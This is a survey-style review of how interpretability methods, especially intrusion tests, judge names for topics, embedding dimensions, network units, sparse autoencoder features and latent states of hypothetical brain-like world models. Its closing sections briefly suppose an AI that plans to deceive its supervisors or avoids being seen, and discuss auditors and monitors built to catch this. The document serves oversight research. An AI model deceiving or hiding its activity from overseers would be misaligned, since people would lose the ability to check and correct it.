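People still need to check a sample of the labels. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) compared labels from an OpenAI model with those from Google and Anthropic models on 32,768 texts, but people only roughly inspected about 200 labels. The models' consistency makes it unlikely that one company's quirks explain the results, but all three models could still share errors. Hossain and colleagues instead recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the errors that judges share.

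People should give their own answers before they see the model's label. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts assigned topics to paragraphs of transcripts with and without a language model's suggestions. Only 44.0% of the topics the model assigned matched the experts' unaided answers, and it found 57.7% of the topics the experts had assigned. Suggestions raised the experts' speed from 96 to 225 words per minute, which is close to normal reading speed and leaves little time to question a suggestion.

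A sample of this kind can be fairly small if the aim is only to detect serious problems. If people reject 10 of 100 randomly chosen labels, the true error rate is probably between 5% and 18%. That range is precise enough to decide whether to use the labels for browsing a collection, but the sample doesn't show which of the unchecked labels are wrong.

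## Intrusion tests on features of neural networks, 2012 to 2026

Researchers can run an intrusion test on anything that ranks items, not just topics, by taking a few items from the top of the ranking and planting one from further down. Each internal variable of a neural network provides such a ranking, because it is more active for some inputs than for others. From 2012, researchers therefore extended the test from topics to word embeddings, then to image networks and large language models.

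### Word embeddings

Word embeddings give similar words similar vectors, but a single dimension, or position in the vector, usually has no obvious meaning. In 2012, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell used word intrusion to test embeddings designed to be easier to interpret, in which most numbers are zero and none are negative.

In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) explain why people might understand such embeddings more easily. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its erratic weather and large bridges, but wouldn't list things it lacks, such as the Statue of Liberty. They trained a neural network to convert ordinary embeddings with 300 dimensions into sparse ones with 1,000, then tested 300 dimensions of each kind. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a dimension's four highest-ranked words and an intruder, which came from the bottom half of that dimension and the top tenth of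 another. Three workers answered each question, and the table shows how often the majority answer was right, compared with 20% for guessing.

| Starting embedding | Original dimensions | Earlier sparse method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

The original dimensions were barely better than random word lists. One of GloVe's strongest dimensions for "mathematics" had the top words "robes", "tito", "aviation", "backward" and "dioceses". *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) introduced the earlier sparse method. In its intrusion test, agreement between three judges rose from 57% for ordinary vectors to 71% for sparse ones.

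Subramanian and colleagues chose their settings using the automatic coherence score that Lau and colleagues had developed for topics. Higher coherence made the new vectors less faithful to the original embeddings, so they had to limit how much accuracy they would give up. Using 2,000 or more dimensions made the dimensions clearer, but the embeddings did much worse on practical tasks. If every word had its own dimension, each dimension would be perfectly clear, but the embedding would contain no information about which words are similar.

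Word intrusion became the usual test for this purpose, and *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls it the de facto standard. Most versions do not use labels, but *Word Equations* (2020) gave some participants a dimension's label as a hint. Participants found the intruder significantly more often with the hint, so the labels must have contained some useful information. But even a vague label could have helped, because the intruder was a random word from the bottom half of the dimension.

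### Units in image networks

For image networks, researchers replaced the word lists with pictures. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) studied units in GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs. Participants saw reference pictures that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

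The experiment compared ordinary photographs with synthetic images as reference pictures. A computer had adjusted the synthetic images step by step to activate the unit as strongly as possible, and researchers often used such images to work out what a unit detects. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. With a single reference picture, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than other participants.

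Participants did this without naming the unit. But the task was deliberately easy, because both new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's range. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. Accuracy with photographs was about 80%, and it was slightly lower for the newest networks than for GoogLeNet, although the newest networks classified images much better. When the researchers chose less extreme photographs, accuracy fell sharply. People had apparently learned what activates a unit most strongly, but much less about the rest of its range.

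*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested whether people could predict how changing a picture would affect a unit's activity. The 323 online participants saw versions of the same picture, each with a different part covered, and judged which version changed the unit's activity less. Zimmermann and colleagues reported that synthetic images again helped, but no more than photographs did. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced an automatic score that correlates well with these human results.

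### Sparse autoencoders and automatic explanations

A single neuron in a language model is often active in several unrelated contexts, so it has no good name. Researchers therefore train a *sparse autoencoder* to rewrite the activity of a whole layer as a combination of a few features out of many. For a layer whose activity is the vector x, it computes

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

The vector h contains one number per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the rebuilt activity. Training minimises

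‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ hᵢ

where ‖x − x̂‖² penalises inaccurate rebuilding and λ Σ hᵢ penalises feature activity. Suppose that three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the layer's activity is (1.2, 1.6). The autoencoder could rebuild it exactly from 1.2 of the first feature and 1.6 of the second, or from 2 of the third alone. The penalty is 2.8λ for the pair and 2λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. Some versions have no such penalty and simply keep the k most active features.

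An autoencoder often has tens of thousands of features, too many to name by hand. The usual automatic procedure goes back to a 2023 study of neurons by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A language model reads examples on which a neuron was active and writes an explanation. A language model then uses only the explanation to predict how active the neuron is at each point in a text. The explanation's score depends on how well the predictions correlate with the real activity.

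Predicting exact activity is expensive, so later versions only ask whether a feature is active. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of correct answers for M texts:

Score = (1/M) × Σₘ 1(prediction for text m is correct)

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested each of 100 neurons on ten texts that activated it and ten that did not. GPT-4o mini wrote the explanations and predicted which texts activated each neuron. The average score was 0.866 for a network designed to have few active neurons and 0.565 for an ordinary one, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

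The score also depends on which texts the researcher uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), scores were significantly lower on random excerpts than on a mix of random excerpts and those that activated the feature most strongly. An explanation may therefore fit a feature's strongest examples but not its weaker ones.

Unlike word intrusion, this procedure tests a name. If a feature scores badly, the feature may have no clear meaning, or the language model may have missed its meaning or made poor predictions from a good explanation.

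### An intruder test for features

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) returned to the intrusion test, which let them evaluate features without explaining them first. They used sparse autoencoders for four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Each puzzle had four short texts that activated a feature and one intruder that activated other features but not that one. Random guessing would identify the intruder 20% of the time.

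Each text was 32 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Paulo and Belrose highlighted the activating tokens in the genuine texts and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder, so the highlighting alone didn't identify it. To test more than the strongest examples, they divided each feature's activity into ten levels and took all four genuine texts in a puzzle from the same level.

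They did the human test themselves, on 56 features. Average accuracy was 65%, rising to 78% for the strongest levels of activity. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The scores for single features are less certain, because a person saw only about 10 to 20 puzzles for each. With 15 puzzles, a feature whose true accuracy is 65% would usually score between 40% and 87%.

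Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same test with 50 puzzles per feature. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, although it tended to score features as less clear than people did. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two human judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87. Four of the five language models tested matched the human scores fairly closely, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.84. The fifth, the small Llama 3.1 8B, found only 27% of the intruders.

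These four models agreed with each other even more closely, at 0.85 to 0.91. This may be partly because they make some of the same mistakes, but their scores were also less noisy than the human ones because each model did 100 puzzles per feature in this comparison. Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that needs much less computation, using a small embedding model to measure how similar a feature's examples are to each other, but its correlation with human scores was only 0.48.

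In another version of the test, all five texts activated the feature, but one did so at a different level. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak example among four very strong ones 51% of the time. If a feature only marked whether something was present, its strong and weak examples should look alike, and Llama should do no better than the 20% expected from guessing. With a strong example among weak ones, its accuracy fell to about 13%, possibly because the strong example looked the most typical and Llama rejected a vaguer one. Whatever the reason, a name based only on the strongest examples may not fit the weak ones.

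### Understanding without a short name

Paulo and Belrose question the assumption that an interpretable feature's meaning must fit into a short phrase. They call a feature interpretable if a person can intuitively understand it and so tell active examples from inactive ones. They add that the usual procedure requires many decisions about prompts and examples, and that these decisions can change the scores even though the features stay the same.

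Their results and the experiments with images support the claim that people can recognise a pattern without having a name for it. For instance, a feature for a particular tone of irritated politeness might be easy to recognise but hard to put into words. A low explanation score would then be a poor reason to discard it.

But as with topics, two people can find the same intruder with different meanings in mind. If four texts mention frying pans, one person may think of cooking and another of metal objects, and they would disagree about whether the feature responds to a text on car parts. Names also help people find features, since someone looking for features related to medical advice can search thousands of names but can't read thousands of sets of examples.

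### Features that miss similar texts

In an intruder test, all the genuine examples come from texts on which the feature was active, so the test can't show whether the feature is inactive on other texts of the same kind. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed GPT-4.1 mini 15 activating examples for each feature, without a description of the feature, and had it write ten similar texts. A feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts on which it is active.

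Most features had high sensitivity, but some with a clear meaning did not. Among the features tested in an autoencoder with a million features, 1,347 had an explanation score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth. A feature whose examples are all harmful requests might therefore miss many other harmful requests.

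To check whether the new texts were just bad imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare them with the original examples without knowing where each text came from. Of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature, people rated 79% as indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the feature.

One known cause of low sensitivity is a specific feature taking over some of a general feature's cases. For example, a feature for mathematics may not activate on algebra because another feature already covers it. This may help explain why average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, which have room for more specific features.

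Low sensitivity may be more common than these figures suggest. Tian and colleagues kept only 2,061 of their initial 10,000 features, removing those with too few examples and those that often stopped activating when they shortened the examples. This filtering was necessary for a fair test, but they note that it may have favoured simpler features.

### Replacing real activity with predictions

A feature can also be inactive where its explanation predicts activity. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested how much this matters by replacing real activity with predictions. They trained a network similar to a sparse autoencoder to imitate part of one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The trained network had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time.

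For each feature, Llama 3 8B read the explanation and the text so far, then rated how active the feature should be from 0 to 10. Paulo and Belrose adjusted the ratings to match the usual distribution of the feature's activity and put the adjusted values into Pythia. Pythia then predicted the next word about as badly as when they set this part of the layer's output to zero. A program that ignored the explanations and marked every feature as inactive would have done only slightly worse.

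The main problem was false alarms. Before the adjustment, the predictions wrongly marked about 20% of inactive features as active. That amounts to about 6,500 features at each point in the text, compared with 32 that were really active. Even if the predictions caught all 32, only about one in 200 of the features they marked as active would be right. The same error rates would give a score of 90% on a test with ten texts where a feature is active and ten where it is not.

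Adjusting the predictions removed most of the false alarms but also many correct predictions. The result depends partly on the method, since a better estimate of the distribution worked better than setting the output to zero. Both language models were small, and the explanations were only one sentence long. Larger models with more detailed explanations would probably do better, but they would need to be right about inactive features far more than 99% of the time, because at 99% there would still be over 300 false alarms.

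A newer method trains the explanations themselves, based on how well a network's activity can be rebuilt from them. In a *natural language autoencoder*, one language model describes the activity in words, and another tries to rebuild the activity from the description. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that researchers found these descriptions informative for three Claude models. But the descriptions also included false claims about the text the model had read, and further training did not make such claims less frequent. Evidently, a description can help rebuild the activity even if it is partly wrong.

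### Names for features of random networks

An explanation may correctly predict a feature's activity but reveal little about what the network has learned. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of different sizes and on copies with random weights. The copies had learned nothing from text, so one might expect explanations of their features to score much worse.

In the test, a language model used a feature's explanation to judge whether the right tokens in a text were highlighted. For the larger models, trained and random networks often had similar scores. The scores differed more clearly for the smallest models. In a control in which every occurrence of a token got a new random vector, scores were close to chance, so the test did not always give high scores.

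Many features of the random networks seem to respond to just one or a few tokens. Even a random network produces a similar pattern of activity each time it processes the same word, and an autoencoder can find that pattern. An explanation such as "the word 'river'" may be accurate, but it describes the text more than it describes anything the network has learned.

Heap and colleagues measured how specific each feature was by calculating the entropy of its activity across tokens. Entropy is 0 if all the activity falls on one token, and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. It rose in later layers of the trained networks, as one would expect if the features there were more abstract, but stayed low in the random networks.

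Heap and colleagues did not use an intruder test, but features that respond to single words would probably also pass one easily, because the same word would be highlighted in four of the five texts. A randomized copy of the network is therefore a useful control for either method, much as shuffled word lists are for topic labels.

### Features that change between runs

Like the topics of neural topic models, the features of a sparse autoencoder can change from one training run to the next. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. Other studies it cites found that the features as a group cover similar directions across runs, and that the unstable features contribute little to reconstructing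 the network's activity.

Ghosh and colleagues instead varied the amount of data, comparing autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with ones trained on 500 million. They paired each feature with its closest match and counted it as shared if the direction that detects it and the direction that rebuilds it each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the match's corresponding direction. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features were shared at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. For another type, the shares were 28% and 47%.

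The smaller amounts of data were often enough to reconstruct the network's activity well. Explanation scores did not rise steadily with more data, and sometimes fell. So researchers cannot tell from reconstruction quality or explanation scores whether another run would produce the same features.

Weakly matched features could also get completely different names. One feature's explanation was about medical words, especially cancer and other diseases, while its match's was about mathematical expressions and code. In one strongly matched pair, the explanations from the two runs were nearly the same, and both described comparative words such as those before "than". Anyone who names a feature should therefore record which autoencoder it came from, since the same feature number in another run may refer to something else.

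### Features of a protein model

The intruder test can also be used on inputs other than ordinary language. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, so the examples were short stretches of these chains with some amino acids highlighted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for the intruder among five examples, using each protein's name and nearby notes from a protein database.

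At first, the test failed even on 20 control features known to mark particular amino acids. The judge's accuracy was 17% when the researchers limited its answers to 16 tokens, and it rose to 97% when they allowed 512. Without the controls, they might have concluded that the features had no clear meaning.

Of 141 features in the main test, 17 passed, meaning Claude found the intruder at least half the time. But Claude was mostly just checking whether the highlighted amino acids were the same. A simple rule that used only the amino acids found 36.3% of all intruders, compared with 34.3% for Claude, and 16 of the 17 features also passed with this rule. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders with the same highlighted amino acids, so that the judge has to consider the context.

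They also had the same language model separately write descriptions of the features, and checked these against the protein database. The descriptions named the right amino acid for all 17 features, as expected, because the model had seen it highlighted. Their claims about the amino acid's context matched the database in 11 of the 16 cases the researchers could test.

One of the best descriptions was of histidine, an amino acid, in a short pattern found in enzymes called kinases. The histidines that activated this feature were 114 times as likely to be in the pattern as histidines in general, but the feature was active in only nine of the 23 places where the pattern occurred. A feature for amino acids that bind zinc failed the intruder test with a score of 42%, even though the database supported its description.

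Jedryszek and Crook also tested whether they could save money by judging only features that reappeared in other training runs. Of the 17 most stable features, nine (53%) passed the intruder test, compared with 6.5% of the others. But judging only those 17 would have missed four of the five passing features that the researchers linked to functional sites in proteins. It is therefore reasonable to examine the most stable features first, as long as the others are not ignored. The study covered one layer of one model and had no human judges, so these proportions may differ with other layers, models or judges.

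### Topics built from features

Features can also replace words in a topic model. In *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, including Blei, built such models from features of Gemma 2 9B. They counted how often each feature was strongly active in a document and gave these counts to a topic model such as LDA in place of word counts. Each topic is then a distribution over features, and people see descriptions of the top features instead of the top words.

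Using neural network features in LDA can capture themes that a text expresses without a fixed vocabulary. For Phillis Wheatley's poem "On Being Brought from Africa to America", ordinary LDA found religion and two broad poetic themes. The version with features also found religion, along with one topic on history and civic life and another on race and cultural identity.

Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the usual rating and intrusion tasks on eight collections. The table compares LDA with its feature-based version on four of them. Ratings run from 1 to 3, and random guessing would find 17% of the intruders.

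| Collection | Rating, LDA | Rating, features | Intruders found, LDA | Intruders found, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 2.83 | 2.77 | 77% | 85% |
| US bills | 2.96 | 2.88 | 71% | 81% |
| Short comments on Reddit | 2.20 | 2.77 | 56% | 80% |
| Poems | 2.30 | 2.61 | 55% | 73% |

On the Reddit comments and poems, the feature-based topics scored clearly better on both tasks. On Wikipedia and the bills, they scored better on the intrusion task but slightly worse on ratings. The comparison isn't quite even, because a descriptive phrase gives the judge more information than a single word.

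An automatic labeler wrote the descriptions, and the judge saw only these descriptions. If several were wrong in the same way, the topic could look coherent and still misrepresent the documents. Zheng and colleagues removed features that looked unreliable and also tested the topics against documents. GPT-4.1 compared the topics that two models had assigned to each document and chose the set that described the document better. A feature-based model came first in 14 of 16 comparisons across collections and ways of displaying the topics.

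For two of the collections, 68 people also ranked the models' topics for sample documents. Their results had rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.95 with GPT-4.1's. People ranked feature-based models first in three of the four conditions, so the advantage was not just a language model's preference for descriptions written by another language model.

Because each feature is a direction in the network's activity, Zheng and colleagues could also add a topic's direction to the activity while Gemma was writing. When they added an immigration topic found in the US bills, Gemma continued the words "A text about" with a passage on temporary residents. The effect depended on how strongly they added the direction. With a topic about college and professional sports, Gemma wrote about the coronavirus at strength 20 and didn't write about basketball until strength 30.

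## Naming latent states in brain-like world models

The features in these studies came from networks that stayed fixed while people examined them. Some AI safety researchers worry more about *brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical general AI that learns and acts by principles similar to those of the human brain and keeps learning as it works. Its *world model*, the part that represents and predicts its surroundings, would contain *latent states*, internal variables that it infers from its inputs and that nobody has named in advance. Someone auditing such an AI, perhaps to find out whether it plans to deceive its supervisors, would have to work out what those states stand for.

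No AI with a brain-like world model exists, so nobody has tested names for its latent states. The evidence comes from small world models, brain scans, and the earlier work on topics and features.

### What such a model would contain

One influential theory of how the brain models the world is *predictive coding*, which Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*. In this theory, the cortex is a stack of levels. Each level keeps an estimate of what is happening, and higher levels keep more abstract estimates. Each level sends a prediction to the level below and gets back the prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual activity there. The errors quickly correct the estimates and slowly adjust the connections between levels, so that later predictions improve.

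To correct an estimate, a level combines the prediction from above with the evidence from below and weights each by its reliability, which is 1 divided by its variance. Suppose the level above predicts that a cup is 10 cm away, with a variance of 4, and the input suggests 14 cm, with a variance of 1. The new estimate is

(10 × 1/4 + 14 × 1) / (1/4 + 1) = 13.2 cm

If the level above had predicted 20 cm, the same input would have produced an estimate of 15.2 cm. A state's value therefore depends on both the prediction from the level above and the input.

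Higher levels also change more slowly. In Rao and colleagues' example, someone goes to a grocery store for avocados. "Driving to the store" lasts for many minutes, while the movements it involves change from second to second.

A newer version of the theory adds actions. At each level, one function predicts the next state from the current state and action,

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

and another chooses the action. A higher-level state can determine which function f the level below uses, such as the rules for how one's position changes in a particular room. A state like this stands for how things will change, so no single picture shows what it means.

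*Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) proposes building world models from two simpler parts. In a *hidden Markov model*, a hidden state takes one of a limited number of values and moves between them with learned probabilities. In a *switching linear dynamical system*, continuous quantities such as position follow a linear rule selected by a discrete switch. A ball might need one rule for flight and another for the bounce.

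Learning sets the parameters of all these models but doesn't name the values of their hidden states. Renumbering these values leaves every prediction unchanged, just as renumbering topics does in LDA, so "State 3" is no more informative than "Topic 43".

### Byrnes on unlabeled world models

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, published a series of posts on brain-like AGI in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he argues that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum have to learn everything useful they do within a lifetime. An AGI that worked this way would start with no knowledge and store what it learned in huge data structures, "a mountain of unlabeled information". The information would include simple facts, such as the usual colour of tires, and tricks for kinds of math problems that nobody could easily describe.

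Byrnes thinks people might be able to understand any given entry with enough time, but he gives four reasons not to rely on this for safety. Some entries may be too hard to describe, like the thousands of unspoken rules of thumb that a charismatic salesperson uses. If each entry takes careful study, people can't get through millions of them. The AI would also keep learning, so its developers would have to keep pausing it to reanalyse it. And a developer that kept pausing might lose out to a less careful competitor running 100,000 AGIs at full speed.

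He added these objections after talking to people who considered interpretability a "silver bullet", as he explains in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026). He supports interpretability research as one part of a plan. In his view, all four problems would remain even if a brain-like world model were easier to understand than a language model, as some people argue.

These arguments are about a system that does not exist, and they come with a disputed theory of the brain. Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists to reject the theory because they think the cortex has built-in modules. But the objections about scale and constant change apply to any system that learns millions of variables and keeps revising them, whether or not the theory is right.

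According to Byrnes, the brain also has a naming problem. The magazine Asterisk describes his view that a mostly hardwired *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, produces innate reactions and rewards. People feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, but evolution could not have specified which neurons would represent "scientist". Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls *Thought Assessors* learn to predict the innate reactions from activity in the world model, and learn to ignore inputs that don't help with the prediction.

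Byrnes has suggested that programmers could train extra assessors to monitor an AGI, perhaps 30,000, one for every word in the dictionary. People would label videos, and each assessor would learn which activity in the AGI's world model goes with its word. This reverses the usual order, because people choose the names before training finds the matching states. Nobody would have to name millions of states, but the method could miss any state that nobody had thought of a word for.

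### The case for readable models

Other researchers expect a world model with the right structure to be readable. In *Noumenal Labs White Paper*, Ramstead, Pattisapu and colleagues (2025) start from the free energy principle, which holds that anything that persists in an environment must come to model it. They argue that the basic elements of human thought are simple models of everyday objects that move and collide, because people live among such objects. A machine built from the same elements would divide up the world as people do, so people and machines could understand each other.

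They define an object by its *Markov blanket*, the set of variables that statistically separates it from its surroundings. This definition focuses on how the object affects other things at this boundary, not on what happens inside. A volume of gas contains a vast number of particles, but its temperature, pressure and density are enough to predict its effects on its surroundings. Someone reading the model would therefore see three familiar quantities. Each object also interacts with only a few others at a time, so a person could follow one interaction without understanding the whole model.

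This argument is good for balls and containers but weaker for what an auditor most needs to find. Deceiving a supervisor, for example, has no typical shape or movement, and its boundary is hard to define. The white paper sets out design principles but does not test whether people understand the resulting states. Ramstead and colleagues also consider language an imprecise description of both the world and human thought. If they are right, a short label could lose much of what a state represents, even in a model that divides up the world as people do.

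*Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (2023) makes the stronger claim that committing to an explicit generative model, at one level, "dissolves the explainability problem". Active inference is a theory in which an agent uses one model both to interpret its inputs and to choose its actions. An explicit model makes some things clear, such as which variables influence which others, but not necessarily what those variables mean. LDA is also an explicit generative model. In 2003, Blei and colleagues wrote down exactly how its topics produce words, and researchers are still working on how to find out what the topics mean.

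Rao and colleagues also expect hierarchy to make AI systems easier to interpret, but they present this as a proposal, not a result. Da Costa and colleagues list interpretability as something structured world models have already achieved. Their table marks safety demonstrations as still to come and scaling as only partly achieved, so the interpretable models are fairly small.

*Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (2025) aims for a large world model in a symbolic language, which people could read like a computer program. Its main evidence is that people already understand complicated things, such as an economy or a human body, by dividing them into parts and combining the parts, in steps simple enough for working memory. The agenda infers that the world itself has this layered structure, and that a program searching for the shortest description of enough data would find it.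 To keep the result readable, the agenda proposes measuring length in a language such as Python. An opaque neural network would then count as very long, because its description would have to list every parameter separately.

The human mind is a weaker precedent than it seems, because people can use their own world models without being able to explain them to anyone else, as Byrnes's salesperson does. According to a footnote in the agenda, people may grasp parts of their world models only by intuition, although the research should produce a world model that people can understand completely. Another goal is a world model without an agent attached, which would avoid some of the problems of an AI that keeps learning as it acts.

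*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* suggests that a consistent format might let people interpret a whole world model at once. That would answer Byrnes's objection about scale, but it is still a conjecture. Topic models again give reason to doubt it, because all LDA topics have the same format and people still have to interpret them one by one.

### How researchers name states now

In existing systems, some states have names because the designers built in their meanings. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, which learns simple video games where single-coloured shapes move around the screen. It represents each object by a set of numbers. Fixed formulas connect these numbers to the pixels, so some always give the object's position, others its colour, and others its width and height, and their meanings don't have to be inferred.

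AXIOM learns its other states by playing. It sorts objects into types and divides their movements into simple patterns. The researchers' examples of these patterns include "ball in free flight" and "paddle moving left". AXIOM also learns clusters of situations that predict rewards and changes of movement. To interpret these clusters, the researchers plotted each one at its position on the screen and coloured it by expected reward. In one game, a cluster that predicted punishment was at the bottom of the screen, where the player misses the ball.

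These names were given by hand, much as Blei and colleagues named topics in 2003. Naming by hand is more convincing here because the researchers know the rules of the games and can check a name against them. For the same reason, such games would be a good first trial for intrusion tests on latent states. Position and colour could serve as controls, since if people fail on those, the test is probably badly designed rather than the state meaningless.

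AXIOM still played competitively with its built-in structure. After 10,000 steps, it had earned a higher average total reward than two neural-network systems in six of ten games and matched the better of the two in two more. But its designers had to build in the assumptions about objects by hand, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

AXIOM's learned states can also change after someone has named them, so that the names no longer fit. AXIOM adds a new component when the existing ones don't explain an observation well enough, and every 500 frames it tries to merge some of its clusters. When the researchers changed the colours of the objects halfway through a game, AXIOM added new object types and had to relearn how they behaved. If someone had already named one of the old types "ball", the ball on the screen would now have belonged to a new type with no name. When the researchers changed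 the shapes instead, AXIOM still recognised the types.

Another way to name states is to predict what they should represent. *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025) describes a robot that handles balls, a dish, a pan and a lid. The researchers expected its slowly changing states to represent the progress of the task, such as where the balls and lid were, and its fast-changing states to represent more immediate information. They also expected each abstract action the robot learned to match a meaningful behaviour, such as moving a ball from the dish to the pan.

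The researchers checked whether carrying out an abstract action had the outcome that the world model predicted. This tests the predictions, but the slow states could improve them even while representing something other than the task's progress. A more direct check would be to move the lid by hand and see whether the slow states change accordingly.

### Names for patterns in the brain

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they have to say what a pattern of brain activity represents. For *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex* (2016), Huth, de Heer and colleagues scanned seven people while they listened to more than two hours of stories. They modeled how activity in each *voxel*, a small block of brain tissue, depended on the meanings of the words. They represented each word's meaning by how often it occurred near each of 985 common words.

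The researchers found four main dimensions of meaning that the participants shared. To interpret these dimensions, the researchers sorted words into twelve clusters and named each by hand, with labels such as "tactile", "violent" and "social". One end of the first dimension was mainly about people and their interactions, and the other about physical and numerical descriptions. These names have the same weakness as hand-written topic labels, because they depend on what the researchers saw in lists of words.

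Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested their names for voxels in *A generative framework to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories in language neuroscience*. They first fitted models that predicted each voxel's activity from a language model's representation of text. They then searched for short phrases that should activate a voxel strongly, and a language model summarised what the phrases had in common, such as food preparation. To test these explanations, they had a language model write new stories in which each paragraph matched one of them.

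When the participants returned to the scanner for the new stories, voxels generally responded more strongly to the paragraphs written for them than to other paragraphs. The explanations worked better for voxels whose activity the original models had predicted well. The stronger responses are evidence for the names, because a wrong explanation would probably have produced paragraphs that did not activate the voxel. But they don't show what else activates the voxel, so its meaning could be broader than its name.

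The same test would be easier to run on a world model than on a brain. A voxel contains a very large number of neurons, and a scanner measures their activity only indirectly. With a world model, a developer could record a latent state exactly and present as many new scenes as needed.

### An invented example

Suppose a household robot has a brain-like world model, and auditors want to name state 4812. They take short recordings from four moments when the state was strongly active. The recordings show a child carrying a full glass, a plate sticking out over the edge of a table, a person on a ladder set on uneven ground, and someone adding a box to a wobbly pile. A fifth recording, the intruder, comes from a moment when the state was inactive and shows someone washing a plate.

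If 13 of 15 people pick the intruder, they have almost certainly seen some pattern, since guessing would be right only 20% of the time. One of them suggests the name "something is about to fall". Others might prefer "unstable object" or "be careful", and the puzzle result doesn't show which name is best. A recording of a plate in the middle of a table would be a harder intruder, because people could pick it out only by noticing that the plate is safe there.

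Other people then apply the name to new moments without knowing when the state was active, much as people in *PROXANN* applied their topic names to new documents. Suppose that the state is active in 200 of these moments, and that the name fits 120 of them and 30 others. *Recall* is the share of active moments that the name fits, and *precision* is the share of the moments fitting the name in which the state is active:

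Recall = 120 / 200 = 0.60

Precision = 120 / (120 + 30) = 0.80

The auditors may be able to improve the name by looking at its mistakes. Perhaps the 80 missed moments include a toddler reaching for a hot stove, and the 30 extra ones include leaves about to drop from a tree. "Harm is about to happen" would then be a better name. The auditors would have to test it on a new set of moments, because they chose it to fit the first set. If it fits 170 of 200 active moments in the new set and 40 inactive ones, recall rises to 0.85 and precision stays about the same, at 0.81.

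False alarms could make precision far lower in normal operation, as in Paulo and Belrose's attempt to replace real activity with predictions. Suppose the first set contained 200 inactive moments, which would mean the original name wrongly fit 15% of them. If the state is normally active in only one of every 1,000 moments, precision would drop from 0.80 to 0.004.

Topic intrusion can be adapted too. People watch the robot carry hot soup past a sleeping dog and see the names of four states: "carrying something hot", "animal nearby", "harm is about to happen" and "someone is giving instructions". Three of the states are active, and people have to pick the one that is not. The share of correct answers would be a better score than the topic log odds from 2009, which uses the logarithm of the intruder's weight. LDA gives every topic some weight in every document, but a latent state's activity can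 be exactly zero, where the logarithm is undefined.

A wrong answer would not necessarily mean the name is wrong. If the robot heard an hour ago that a guest was coming, "guest expected" could be active with nothing in the recording to show it, and most people would pick it as the intruder. An auditor should look closely at such cases. If "avoiding being seen" is active while the robot seems to be tidying a shelf, either the name is wrong or the robot is doing something people haven't noticed.

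### How latent states differ from topics

People can start naming a topic from its top words, but a latent state comes only with moments when it was active, and someone has to decide how to show them. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' study recognised what activated a unit from photographs alone, which is good evidence that people can manage without words. But those photographs contained everything the image network had received. A recording of a room shows very little of a robot's memories or plans, so it is only a guess that people would do as well with states that depend on those memories or plans.

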